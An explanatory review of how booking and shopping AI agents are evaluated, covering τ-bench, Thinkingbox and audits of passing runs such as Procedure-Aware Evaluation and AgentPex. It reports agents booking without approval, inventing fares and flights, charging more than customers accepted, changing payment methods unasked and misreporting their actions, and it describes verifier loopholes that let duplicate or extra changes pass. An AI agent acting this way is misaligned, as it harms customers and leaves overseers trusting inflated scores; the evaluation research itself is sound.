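# Evaluating whether booking and shopping agents ask clarifying questions and check availability before they act

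## What is measured, and why the final result does not show it

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, that carries out a task by calling software tools over several steps. A booking or shopping agent uses tools for a travel site, a restaurant's reservation book or an online shop to get what a customer has asked for in ordinary language. *T1-Bench* (2026), a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) for customer-service agents, covers the usual operations of searching, filtering, booking, and changing or cancelling a booking. Researchers and companies evaluate such agents by running them on prepared tasks in a mock shop or booking site and scoring what they did. The result is the easiest thing to score, but an agent can make a mistake much earlier and still end up with the right reservation.

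The customer writes a request, and the model responds with either a message to the customer or a tool call, which is a short structured command such as a search for rooms in a given city on given dates. Ordinary software executes the command and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next message or call. This loop continues until the customer has nothing more to ask. Some calls are read actions, which look something up without changing anything, such as searching for free rooms or opening the customer's profile. Others are write actions, which do change something, such as booking, paying or cancelling. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) gave the agent in its mock shop seven tools that write and eight that do not. An agent can repeat a read action many times with almost no harm, but a wrong write action can leave the customer with a cancellation fee or a non-refundable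 fare.

An evaluator can grade both the trace and the final state of a run. The trace is the full record of messages, tool calls and tool replies, in order. The final state is what the database contains when the run ends. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. The agent's own report of success is weak evidence, which is a good reason to check the final state. Final-state grading, which compares the database at the end with the correct one, is also practical because it needs only a little code and gives the same verdict every time. Judging a conversation usually takes a person or an LLM judge, a language model that scores the trace against written criteria. Anthropic warns that LLM judges cost more than code, vary from run to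 run and need calibration against human graders.

The customer in these tests is usually also a language model. This simulated user answers the agent's messages in character, using a description, hidden from the agent, of who the customer is and what they want. In τ-bench, it has no access to the agent's tool calls, so, like a real customer, it can only go by the agent's messages to tell what the agent looked up.

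### Asking, checking and getting approval

A careful agent does up to three kinds of checking before it books, and they differ in who holds the missing information.

A request is underspecified when it fits several actions and only the customer can say which one they want. A clarifying question asks for the information the agent needs to choose between those actions. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, tells them to identify which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask where appropriate. The company does not want them to ask about everything, however. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes agents that fill in details on their own while tightly controlling real-world side effects.

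An agent can find some details missing from a request without asking the user. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) contains 130 vague phone tasks built around one invented person with 3,051 recorded past events. It labels each missing detail as either inferable from that history or ask-only. For example, if a user wants a table at "my usual restaurant" tomorrow, the agent can identify the restaurant from past reservations, so asking about it wastes the user's time. The agent does have to ask for the time and party size, because they are specific to this booking.

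An availability check is a read action that confirms, before the write action, that the item or slot is available. The agent has to get this information from the booking system because the customer doesn't have it. The answer can also go out of date, since a room that is free at noon may be gone by two.

Confirmation is the customer's explicit approval of a specific write action before the agent carries it out. The missing information must again come from the customer, but it does not exist at the start of the conversation because nobody can approve an offer before seeing it. A customer who has written "under €130 a night" has set a limit but has not agreed to pay €354 for a particular room.

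*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) sorts its test tasks along nearly the same lines, and its running example includes all three problems. A customer wants to return a shirt and buy it in a larger size. The agent finds several shirts in the order history and has to ask which one to return. It looks up the larger size and finds none in stock. It then finds that a price has gone up and needs approval before it buys. The order of steps is not fixed. In this example, the agent has to open the order history before it can know that the request is ambiguous. One message can also serve two purposes. "Three nights, €354 in all, shall I book?" asks for approval and lets the customer correct a wrong guess about the number of nights, though a customer in a hurry may say yes without checking.

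### One request, five traces

In an invented example, a customer writes, "Book me a hotel in Lyon for the conference next week, nothing too expensive." The conference runs from Tuesday to Thursday. The customer wants to stay three nights, from Monday evening to Thursday, and spend at most €130 a night, but neither the dates of the stay nor the limit is recorded anywhere. The customer's stored profile specifies a single, non-smoking room, the card to charge, and the employer's address for the invoice. The only hotel near the venue under the limit is the Tilleul, at €118 a night. The agent can open the profile, list hotels with their standard rates, check which rooms are available on given dates, and book.

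Here are five ways the run might go.

- Trace A: the agent asks which nights the customer needs and what the price limit is. It looks up free rooms for those nights, finds one at the Tilleul, states the total of €354, gets a yes and books.
- Trace B: the agent asks nothing at all. It guesses Monday to Thursday from the conference dates, looks up free rooms, takes the cheapest and books it. The guess happens to be right.
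- Trace C: the agent asks about the nights and the price limit, takes the Tilleul's standard rate from the hotel list, gets a yes to €354 and books, without ever looking up whether the hotel has a room on those nights. It happens to have one.
- Trace D: the agent asks about the nights and the price limit and looks up free rooms, but this time the Tilleul is full. The agent says so. The customer decides to stay with a friend instead, and the agent books nothing.
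- Trace E: the agent asks six questions, about the nights, the price limit, single or double, smoking or non-smoking, the card and the invoice address. The profile already answers the last four. Then it looks up free rooms, states the total, gets a yes and books.

Runs A, B, C and E all add the same row to the reservations table: this customer, Hotel Tilleul, Monday to Thursday, one single room, €354. An evaluator who compares that row with the correct one cannot tell the four runs apart. Run D leaves the table unchanged, as would a run in which the agent crashed on its first step.

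The agent in trace B guessed, and the customer got the right room. But an evaluation should predict how the agent will handle the next booking, and a correct guess on one booking doesn't make the next guess correct. For a conference from Tuesday to Thursday, stays of two, three and four nights are all plausible. If they are equally likely, an agent that always guesses three nights is wrong for two customers out of three.

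For this reason, *ClarQ-LLM* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2024) counts a correct guess as a failure. In one task, a customer orders garlic bread and a pizza without saying which pizza or what size, and an agent that guesses both correctly without asking still fails. The researchers acknowledge that skipping a question often does no harm when the user only wants information. Someone who asks a chatbot about the source of the Nile, meaning the board game of that name, can correct the misunderstanding with one more sentence, but a mistaken room booking is harder to correct once the agent has made it and paid.

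The harm from a skipped availability check, as in trace C, depends on the software. If the booking tool refuses requests for a full hotel, the agent gets an error message and little harm follows. If the tool accepts whatever the agent enters, the customer may not learn that the hotel is full until they reach the reception desk. Yao and colleagues built safeguards into their tools for some rules and left others to the agent. Their tools return an error for a payment method missing from the customer's profile, but the agent has to enter the right number of paid bags. A skipped confirmation may leave no mark on the final state, and Yao and colleagues concede that a passing score may therefore not be sufficient to show success.

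Agents also seem to make lucky guesses in real tests. Ning and colleagues measured how many of the choices that depended on ask-only details each of seven agents got right. They also measured question recall, the share of the necessary questions that the agent asked. The open-weight model Kimi K3 got 39.3% of those choices right with a recall of 15.9%. Claude Opus 5, the best agent overall, got 51.3% right with a recall of 44.2%. For all seven agents, the share of correct choices was higher than recall. One score is averaged over tasks and the other over all the missing details pooled together, so subtracting one from the other does not give the share of lucky guesses. Still, Kimi K3 could hardly have reached 39.3% without getting a fair number of details right that it never asked about, even though the task writers had tried to pick values that differ from an app's defaults.

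The agents also asked needless questions, the fault in trace E. Question precision, the share of an agent's questions that were necessary, ranged from 60% to 77%. The agents asked few questions (most asked one in every four or five tasks), so low recall looks like the bigger problem in these results.

### How evaluators scored bookings before language-model agents

Evaluators of older dialogue systems had already run into part of this. In 1997 Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed a way of scoring spoken dialogue systems that kept what caller and machine achieved apart from how they got there. They wrote each task down as a table of attributes. For a train enquiry the machine must learn the departure city, the arrival city and the time of day from the caller, and the caller must learn the departure time from the machine; an extended version adds whether the caller wants to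 reserve a seat or buy a ticket. The table records who has to learn what, although the scoring makes no use of it. Their example compares two systems. One repeats each item back for a yes or no and needs 23 utterances, the other slips its understanding into the next question and needs 10, and both conversations end with the same table filled in. (Confirmation here means making sure that the machine heard "Torino" correctly, which is a different thing from approval of a purchase.)

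Success in PARADISE is the agreement between the table at the end and the correct one, corrected for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P(A) - P(E)}{1 - P(E)}$$

where $P(A)$ is the observed rate of agreement and $P(E)$ the rate to expect by luck. So luck was already in the formula, but only as an average over many dialogues, with no way to mark a single lucky run. From success the method subtracts the costs of the conversation, such as its length or the number of utterances spent on repairing misunderstandings, with weights fitted to callers' satisfaction ratings. On the made-up data in the paper the cautious system had the higher $\kappa$, 0.78 against 0.56, and yet came out behind overall, because repairs weighed more heavily than success (the difference was a trend only, short of the usual significance threshold). *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes a later trial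 of the method on three working systems, one of them for train schedules.

*MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018) became the standard test for written dialogue. It collected 10,438 conversations in which one crowd worker played a tourist in Cambridge and another played the clerk at an information centre. A typical task was to find a four-star hotel in the centre with free wifi and book it for three people and five nights from Monday. Some tasks began with a request that no entry in the database could meet, so the clerk had to tell the tourist, who then had to fall back on an alternative. *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success* (Nekvinda and Dušek, 2021) explains the two scores that became standard. The Inform rate is the share of dialogues in which the last hotel, restaurant or train that the system offered meets the user's constraints. The Success rate also requires that the system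 gave every detail the user wanted, such as a phone number. The best early model scored 71% on Inform and 61% on Success.

These two scores measure separately whether the system finds the right thing and whether it tells the user about it. Neither counts questions or could have covered availability properly. Nekvinda and Dušek point out that the original database did not record which bookings were possible, because the people playing the clerk were sometimes told to refuse one. During evaluation, some later systems accepted the recorded answer, and others behaved at random.

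Two refinements came close to the distinctions that matter for agents. *Guided Dialog Policy Learning* (2019) scored whether the booked place met every stated constraint, and separately penalized a system for reciting every fact it had about a hotel. Trace E would need a penalty for asking too much, not for telling too much. In 2022, *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* reported rates of nearly 98% for a system that talked to a simulated user, both trained by reinforcement learning.

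*clem:todd* (Chalamalasetti, Hakimov and Schlangen, 2025) applies the approach to language models. Its systems issue separate tool calls to ask a follow-up question, query the database and validate the booking details, so the log contains much of what someone would need to judge the earlier steps. But the two task scores, Inform and Booking Accuracy (whether the system completed the reservation), compare the system's output with the annotated goal. All 117 tasks kept from MultiWOZ's test set end in a booking, so they include no case like trace D.

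## τ-bench: grading by the final state of the database

Much of the later work on booking and shopping agents builds on τ-bench or responds to it. For the benchmark, Yao and colleagues at the company Sierra set up two mock businesses, a shop and an airline. The shop has 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the airline has 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. Agents face 115 tasks in the shop and 50 at the airline. They can read or change the data only through tools, and they start with a written policy that includes rules such as who may cancel a flight and how many bags travel free. The simulated customer follows an instruction that the agent can't see.

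In one shop task, a customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order, so she has to choose. She is instructed to find out how much each option saves and take the one that saves more. The correct ending contains one write action, which returns the bottle and refunds a particular credit card, and the agent's messages must include the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The agent can look things up in any order and word its messages in any way.

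The reward multiplies two checks:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}} \in \{0, 1\}$$

Here $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one, and $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information. If the agent returns the bottle but leaves out one of the two amounts, the run scores 0, the same as if the agent had returned the wrong item.

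Grading by the final state only works if each task has exactly one correct final state. If the instruction left out the payment card, the simulated customer might name a different card in each run, and a good agent would sometimes fail. So Yao and colleagues drafted each instruction, ran an agent on it, read the trace and rewrote the instruction until they found no ambiguity. The customer's opening message can still be vague, because they removed ambiguity only from the hidden instruction. For example, one customer begins by asking about "a couple of exchanges", and the agent has to find out which items he means.

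### Passing once and passing every time

A customer gets one booking, not the best of several, so Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ independent attempts at the same task. If an evaluator runs a task $n$ times and $c$ of the runs succeed, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

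The fraction is the share of all possible selections of $k$ runs in which every run succeeded, and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}$ is the average over tasks. If an agent passes a task in 6 of 8 runs, the estimate is 6/8, or 0.75, for $k=1$, 15/28, or about 0.54, for $k=2$, and 15/70, or about 0.21, for $k=4$. The older measure pass@k, which comes from code generation, is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. For the same eight runs it reaches 1 at $k=3$, because only two runs failed. That measure suits a programmer, who can test three programs and keep the one that works, but not someone booking a hotel, because each attempt can make another reservation.

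In 2024 the best agent, GPT-4o, passed 61% of the shop tasks in a single attempt but fewer than 25% in all of eight.

Because pass^k measures consistency over repeated runs, it usually exposes random guessing but not a fixed assumption that happens to be right. In the Lyon example, an agent that picks two, three or four nights at random has a 1 in 81 chance of being right four times in a row. An agent that always books three nights, assuming that the customer stays for the length of the conference, passes every time without asking, because the hidden customer wants three nights in every run.

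### Skipped steps that leave the reward unchanged

An agent that never learns the travel dates will usually book the wrong flight, because there are dozens of plausible dates, so grading the final state indirectly tests whether the agent asks clarifying questions. The test is weaker when the missing detail is easier to guess, such as whether the customer wants travel insurance, which has only two possible answers. Under the airline's policy, the agent should ask whether a customer who books wants insurance at $30 per passenger. If the simulated customer doesn't want any, an agent that never asks still produces the correct reservation.

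τ-bench has no such indirect measure of confirmation. Both policies require the agent to list the details of a write action and get an explicit yes before carrying it out. But the yes is a message from the customer, so it isn't recorded in the database, and $r_{\text{output}}$ depends only on what the agent's messages contain. In the Mei Davis task, an agent could explain both options, propose the return, wait for her yes and then call the tool. It could also call the tool at once and give her the two amounts afterwards. Both runs would score 1, because the final databases would match and the agent's messages would contain 54.04 and 41.64 in each case.

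Yao and colleagues also removed the policy from the agent's prompt. In the shop, GPT-4o's score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, which suggests that most of its successes came from common sense rather than the written rules. An agent could therefore keep most of its score there without the document that contains the confirmation rule, though it may still have asked for approval, since the description of at least one tool repeats that requirement. At the airline, where the rules are less intuitive, the same change cut the score from 33.2% to 10.8%.

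Even when the agent asks, the simulated customer may not catch its mistakes. In one trace, the customer approved a lamp that the agent recommended without checking whether it had the right features.

Availability checks don't change the database either. In the shop, the exchange tool rejects out-of-stock items, so an agent that skips the check wastes at most one step.

### The case for grading the result

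Evaluators have good reasons to accept these gaps. In the Lyon booking, the agent can open the customer's profile before or after it asks about dates, put its two questions in one message or two, and repeat a search that failed. If an evaluator marked every run against one of these sequences, many good runs would fail over differences that wouldn't matter to a customer. Comparing databases allows for all of these sequences. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also recommends τ-bench because its success criteria are unambiguous and leave no room for subjective judgement.

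Another argument for grading by the final state is that customers want the right room. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) discuss this view under the motto "a win is a win": an agent that succeeds by an unexpected route has shown ability, and evaluators should not prescribe the route. They reply that it matters whether a success would survive a small change in circumstances, which the lucky guess in trace B would not.

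The argument about valid routes is a strong reason not to grade against a fixed sequence of steps, but a much weaker reason not to check a single rule about order. A rule that the customer must say yes before the agent books still lets the agent do everything else in any way, and a run that follows the policy never breaks it. The main obstacle is practical, because code can easily find the booking call in a trace but can't reliably decide whether an earlier message approved that particular booking. Yao and colleagues suggested adding a language model to check whether the agent had followed certain rules.

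### Thinkingbox and the scores of current agents

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) extended final-state grading to 507 tasks in five businesses, including a hotel company, an online shop and a car insurer. Its test, Thinkingbox, comes largely from Microsoft. The simulated customer opens with a fixed request and gives other facts only when the agent asks for them. When the run ends, code compares the database field by field with the correct one and rejects wrong values, missing changes and extra changes. The agent can order its steps as it likes, recover from a failed call and ask additional questions without penalty, so Trace E would pass despite its four needless questions.

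To do well here, an agent needs to understand accurately what the customer wants, and current agents do not yet do well consistently. Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall score, passing 66.5% of single attempts. On the hotel tasks it passed 50%, behind GPT-5.4 at 68%, Kimi K3 at 62% and GPT-6 Astra at 56%. Li and colleagues ran each task 20 times, so pass^20 is the share of tasks that an agent passed on every run. On this measure, Claude Opus 5 scored 47.5%, Kimi K3 17.6%, and the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B 10.9%, although Qwen passed 89% of the tasks at least once.

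Claude Opus 5 passed about 240 of the 507 tasks on all 20 runs. If every task had been equally hard and each attempt had an independent 66.5% chance of success, it would have passed fewer than one task in a thousand on all 20. Its failures are concentrated in the other tasks, so its behaviour on a given kind of request is fairly predictable, good or bad.

Like τ-bench, Thinkingbox can pass an agent that skips a required confirmation. This is a little surprising, because Li and colleagues name updating a record before getting a required confirmation among the faults that motivated the test. They also say that an agent must check the reservation and the availability, among other things, before changing a hotel booking. Yet for 477 of the 507 tasks, the verdict depends only on the final database and the changes made to it. For the other 30, an LLM judge also checks the agent's last message,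 for instance for confidential information about a hotel. The analysis of failures does include missing confirmations, but it covers only runs that had already failed for some other reason. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could make the right change, misreport it to the customer and still pass. They accepted this to keep the variability of LLM judges out of the main score.

### Changes that nobody asked for

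Both τ-bench and Thinkingbox compare the whole final database with the correct one, which should catch an accidental second booking. Other tests run separate checks on the end state and can miss errors that none of the checks cover.

Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, looked for unwanted changes that the verifiers miss by adding one by hand to correct runs and grading the result. AppWorld, which AppWorld-UL extends, is a set of simulated everyday apps. In one task, the agent has to send payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The correct run sends three. Abrich repeated the last request, so one coworker received two, and the run still passed. The tests checked each new request against the amount expected for its recipient, but none counted the requests.

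Abrich tried repeating the final write action in this way on 48 AppWorld tasks, and it produced confirmed errors in 6 of them. One added check on the number of new records per group of tasks rejected all six faulty runs and passed all six correct ones.

For a booking agent, the equivalent would be paying twice because the first payment seemed to hang. Abrich found 29 failed runs among AppWorld's published baseline results in which the agent had issued the same payment request twice. Three published methods for training agents compute their rewards from these tests. The run with the duplicate payment would receive the same reward as the correct run, so training would not discourage the duplicate.

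In WorkArena, where agents fill in business forms through a browser, a script on the page raises a flag if the agent changes a field outside the task. Submitting the form loads a new page, which can erase the flag. Abrich tested this by filling in an extra field. When the verifier ran only once, after submission, it passed all 36 runs whose result Abrich could confirm. Another 48 planned comparisons remained unresolved for technical reasons. Running the verifier after every entry caught some of these changes, but it still passed all eight runs that filled in an extra text or reference field last.

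Abrich designed the edits after reading the verifiers' source code, so the counts prove that the flaws exist but don't measure how often agents trigger them. The planted omissions and wrong values produced no confirmed false passes. Both verifiers were good at confirming that the requested change had been made, but worse at detecting additional changes.

### Faulty answer keys

Final-state grading also depends on the reference database being correct. A note on Princeton HAL's leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks and directs readers to the other 26. Kirgis and colleagues flagged 25 tasks in their own audit, and learned only after finishing that researchers at Amazon AGI had already done one and flagged 24. The two lists share 20 tasks, which is good agreement for independent audits, and both audits found about half of the tasks faulty.

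Kirgis and colleagues sorted their 25 into three kinds:

- In nine tasks, the answer key conflicts with the airline's policy. Five of these involve a cancellation that the policy doesn't allow, so an agent that follows the rules fails.
- In eight, the simulated customer's instruction is ambiguous. One customer wants to cancel a reservation, but the instruction doesn't specify which. Here a clarifying question can't help much, because the simulated customer doesn't know the answer either.
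- In eight, there is an error in the database, the tools or the grading. The tool for cabin upgrades, for example, changes the price and nothing else.

Dropping the faulty tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents, among them GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, from 20.8% to 40.0%. Those averages imply a pass^5 of about 1.6% on the faulty tasks, so the agents almost never passed them reliably, whatever their abilities. This is partly because the audit used very low success rates as one signal for finding suspect tasks.

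The audit also checked only failed runs, to see whether they deserved to pass. On the faulty tasks, a well-behaved agent can score 0, so a run can succeed without a reward of 1. Finding out how many passing runs deserved to fail would require reading their traces.

Reading traces can also produce errors. Kirgis and colleagues gave the same job to two LLM judges, which flagged 35 and 33 of the 50 tasks. Compared with the human audit, about a third of the first judge's flags and a quarter of the second's were false alarms. But reading traces can uncover problems that no pass rate would reveal. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) inspected airline runs and found agents that had booked flights with the wrong credit card. They also found that one agent's setup, which included worked examples, had leaked test data to the agent, and they discarded its results.

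### What τ²-bench changed

A second team at Sierra extended the test in *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025). They kept the shop and the airline and added a telephone company, where the customer can act as well as talk. If mobile data doesn't work, the agent can change settings on the company's side, but only the simulated customer can switch off airplane mode on the phone. The agent has to find out the phone's condition by asking. The researchers measured the effect of this by also letting agents operate everything themselves. Success in a single attempt was 18 percentage points lower for GPT-4.1 when it had to work through a customer, and 25 points lower for o4-mini. Both models are now old, and their scores (34% for GPT-4.1 on the telephone tasks) are of historical interest, but the comparison isolates the difficulty of getting information and cooperation from another person.

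Giving the customer tools also made the simulation more reliable. Human annotators found that the simulated customer made an error in 47% of airline conversations and 16% of telephone ones. Errors serious enough to make the task impossible occurred in 13% of airline conversations and 6% of telephone ones.

τ²-bench has more ways to define success. A task can require a particular database, a condition such as a working connection, certain information in the agent's messages, certain tool calls somewhere in the trace, or a statement about the conversation in plain language, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue." With the last two, an evaluator could require that the agent searched for free seats or that the customer approved the fare. Matching tool calls would establish only that the search took place, however, and not that it came before the booking. The telephone tasks use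 only conditions on the end state. *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on training language models, likewise describes the official scoring as an exact match of the final database. It also notes that a later release of τ²-bench contains more than 75 corrections to the shop and airline tasks.

Those corrections address faulty answer keys, but database comparison has another limit. *Veritas* (2026) found 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench whose reference solution leaves the database unchanged (a separate count from the 24 faulty tasks on Princeton HAL's page). These tasks don't score expected tool calls either. An agent that looks up a booking, finds that the policy rules out the customer's request and declines it leaves the database in the same state as an agent that declines without looking anything up.

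## Procedure-Aware Evaluation and AgentPex: auditing runs that passed

To find out whether an agent looked up a booking before refusing a request, an evaluator has to read the traces of runs that passed. Two projects used LLM judges to do this for hundreds of runs each. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-graded three agents on τ-bench and counted corrupt successes, which are runs that pass final-state grading even though the agent broke a required procedure or misinformed the customer. Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the agent and the business. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) found at least one broken rule in 48 of 58 runs with a perfect score on τ²-bench. Both figures cover every kind of rule, from getting consent for a payment to phrasing things politely, so neither shows how often agents skipped questions,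 checks or confirmations.

### What the agent saw, said and did

Cao and colleagues work at Amadeus, which supplies booking systems to airlines and travel agencies. Their method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation (PAE), adds communicating as a third kind of action alongside reading and writing. It covers every message the agent sends to the customer. Messages count as actions because a customer-service agent mostly makes claims that someone can check. If an agent writes that a fare is $200, for example, someone can check whether a tool returned that figure.

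The agent has three sources to go on: the written policy (with the tool descriptions), the tools' replies, and the conversation so far. PAE runs four consistency checks between these sources and what the agent said and did:

- Data faithfulness: the facts in the agent's messages must come from tool replies that it had already received.
- Policy faithfulness: what the agent tells the customer about the rules must match the written policy.
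- Policy compliance: the agent's actions must follow the policy.
- Execution consistency: the agent must have done what it claims to have done, and must not leave out what it did.

In the paper's running example, a customer wants to move a flight from 5 to 7 March. The booking tool returns a fare of $200, and the policy sets a $50 fee for changes after the first 24 hours. An agent fails on data faithfulness if it gives the fare as $150, on policy faithfulness if it gives the wrong fee, and on policy compliance if it changes the date before the customer agrees. If it deducts $50 and then reports that there was no fee, its report doesn't match what it did.

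PAE therefore covers confirmation wherever the policy requires it, as both of τ-bench's policies do. It covers availability checks less directly. Policy compliance includes an error code for skipping a check that the policy requires. If the policy doesn't require the check, skipping it shows up only when the agent makes a claim about it. In one run, Mistral-Large-3 told a customer that it had checked 22 May and found flight HAT385 for $20 more, but the trace contains no flight search and the flight doesn't exist. An agent that booked without searching and said nothing about availability would pass on data faithfulness.

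None of the four checks covers whether the agent knew enough about what the customer wanted to make a choice. An agent that guesses correctly breaks no rule unless the policy tells it to ask.

### Multiplying success by six judgements

Cao and colleagues add two judgements about how the agent treated the customer: whether it respected the customer's stated wishes (intent adherence), and whether it answered every direct question or explained why not (question fulfilment). The gated score multiplies these and the four consistency checks by ordinary task success:

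$$U' = U \cdot I_{pc} \cdot I_{pf} \cdot I_{ec} \cdot I_{df} \cdot I_{intent} \cdot I_{qf}$$

$U$ is 1 if the run passes τ-bench's own grading. The next four factors are policy compliance, policy faithfulness, execution consistency and data faithfulness, and the last two are intent adherence and question fulfilment. Each is 1 or 0, so one failed judgement anywhere in the run makes the score 0. Cao and colleagues also judged tone, privacy and the use of the right account, but left these out of the product because all three agents scored perfectly on them.

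One of Mistral-Large-3's airline runs shows how this works. Omar Rossi wants to upgrade a basic-economy ticket to economy. The agent tells him that he paid $131, that the new price is an estimated $200, and that the difference is $69. It hasn't looked up the economy fare. He agrees to pay "the $69 difference" from his gift card. The agent calls the tool, which charges $209. After two more changes, the reservation matches the answer key, so $U = 1$. The agent invented a price ($I_{df} = 0$), charged three times what the customer had accepted ($I_{intent} = 0$) and carried out a payment without approval of the actual amount ($I_{pc} = 0$). Cao and colleagues list no other violations, so the remaining factors are 1:

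$$U' = 1 \cdot 0 \cdot 1 \cdot 1 \cdot 0 \cdot 0 \cdot 1 = 0$$

In this run, the agent asked for approval, received a clear yes and then took the write action. A program that checked only for a yes before the payment would have passed the run.

Cao and colleagues say that the agent also invented the old fare of $131, because the booking record showed a payment of $161, but the agent probably had the fare right. The new fares came to $340 and the tool charged $209, a difference of exactly $131. The other $30 in the booking record is what this airline charges one passenger for insurance. This doesn't change the verdict on the run, but it shows that a judge, or a person checking one, can be right about a run and wrong about a particular fault in it.

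### How much of the success was corrupt

Cao and colleagues ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on both of τ-bench's businesses, four times per task, with GPT-4.1 as the simulated customer. GPT-5 was also the judge, and was given the policy, the answer key and the whole transcript. It had to name the turn where each violation occurred. All three agents now have successors, so the rates describe agents from late 2025.

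The table gives the scores before and after gating. The corrupt share is the drop in the success rate divided by the original rate.

| Agent | Business | Success | Gated success | Corrupt share | pass^4 | Gated pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Shop | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Shop | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Shop | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% | 0.46 | 0.03 |
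| GPT-5 | Airline | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% | 0.18 | 0.02 |

On the retail tasks, Mistral scored higher than Kimi before gating but lower afterwards, so someone choosing between them by τ-bench's own score would have picked the agent that broke more rules.

GPT-5's results suggest inconsistency more than inability. In four attempts at each shop task, it completed 87% of the tasks at least once without a flagged violation, but only 24% all four times. Mistral had a clean run on 36% of the tasks.

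The paper also breaks down the airline violations by type. False statements about the policy or the data made up 65% of Kimi's violations and 55% of Mistral's. Kimi told one customer about a 48-hour free cancellation window that isn't in the policy. For GPT-5, the largest group was policy compliance, at 35%. This group includes missing checks and confirmations, but also unauthorized offers of compensation and unnecessary transfers to a human agent. Cao and colleagues don't publish separate counts for these, so we can't tell how often an agent booked without approval, only that it happened in individual cases.

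In one of these, Kimi was moving a customer's flight from Atlanta to Philadelphia. It offered to pay the refund to a travel certificate and gave the second flight's departure time as 5 p.m., although the tool's reply had shown the correct time, 11 p.m. The customer agreed to a summary with both details. The tool then rejected the certificate, and Kimi put the $2,580 refund on a gift card without going back to the customer. The final database was correct because, according to the hidden instruction, the customer was content with the original payment method, which was the gift card. Kimi switched from a certificate to a gift card in the same way in a second run.

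### The phantom booking

In one GPT-5 run, a customer, Sophia Taylor, wants to cancel a basic-economy ticket because of a family emergency. The ticket is uninsured, and the policy doesn't allow a refund. She then asks to move the flight to 22 May, and then to add insurance. GPT-5 correctly refuses all three requests. It then searches for new flights on 22 May, presents three options and summarizes the one she picks, which is two flights for $186, to be paid with a certificate and a credit card. She answers, "Yes, please go ahead and book it." The trace ends there, without a booking call. The database is unchanged, as the answer key requires, and the run scores 1.

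The agent never got a turn to make the booking it seemed to promise, because the simulated customer put the marker that ends the conversation in the same message as her yes. If it had made the booking, the run would have scored 0, because the answer key allows no change to the database. A new booking would still have met the task's two plain-language conditions, that the agent must not cancel or change the old reservation. Cao and colleagues think this may be the best customer service among all the cases they examined, and it scored 1 only because the simulation stopped too early. A second GPT-5 run ended the same way, as a grieving widower approved a $771 booking.

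The phantom booking still counts as a corrupt success because GPT-5 transferred the customer to a human agent even though she had said she didn't want that under any circumstances. So the gated score of 0 is defensible, although the simulator caused one of the two violations in the record.

The paper is less careful about Mistral. In two of the Mistral runs it describes in detail, the customer's yes and the end marker are also in the same message. Cao and colleagues treat the missing tool call in these runs as a sign of systematic model failure, but the traces support that conclusion no better than they do for GPT-5. Elsewhere they attribute four of Mistral's 14 execution failures to the simulator. The stronger evidence against Mistral comes from earlier in these two conversations. One contains the invented flight, and in the other the agent offered business-class seats for three passengers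 at $1,197, which was the price for one.

An empty promise like this can pass only when the answer key contains no change. If the task requires a change, the final state will show that it is missing. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel agent that says it has added a request for a quiet room but leaves that field in the booking empty. PAE would still give such a run 0, because its score is a product whose first factor is the benchmark's own verdict.

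It also inherits the benchmark's mistakes. In one passing run, Mistral cancelled a reservation for a reason that the policy doesn't accept. A database comparison would normally pass such a run only if the answer key included the forbidden cancellation, a fault that Kirgis and colleagues found in five of the original airline tasks. An agent can pass a task like that only by breaking the policy, so every success on it is corrupt.

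### How AgentPex derives its rules

PAE's judge works from the whole policy, whereas AgentPex, which Sharma, Barke and Zorn built at Microsoft, first turns the agent's instructions into a list of separate rules. A language model goes through the instructions and tool descriptions sentence by sentence and extracts every explicit directive that can be checked in a trace. It is prompted to leave out good practice that the text doesn't state. For the airline, this produced 68 rules about what the agent may say, including when it must get confirmation, and 36 about the order and combination of steps. One of those 36 includes the requirement that the agent make only one tool call at a time. AgentPex also lists forbidden tool sequences and the permitted arguments for each tool.

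The model also uses the customer's task to predict a plan, meaning a series of tool calls, and a final state. AgentPex therefore needs no hand-written answer key. Each LLM judge then scores the trace from 0 to 100 against one list or prediction, while ordinary code checks for forbidden sequences.

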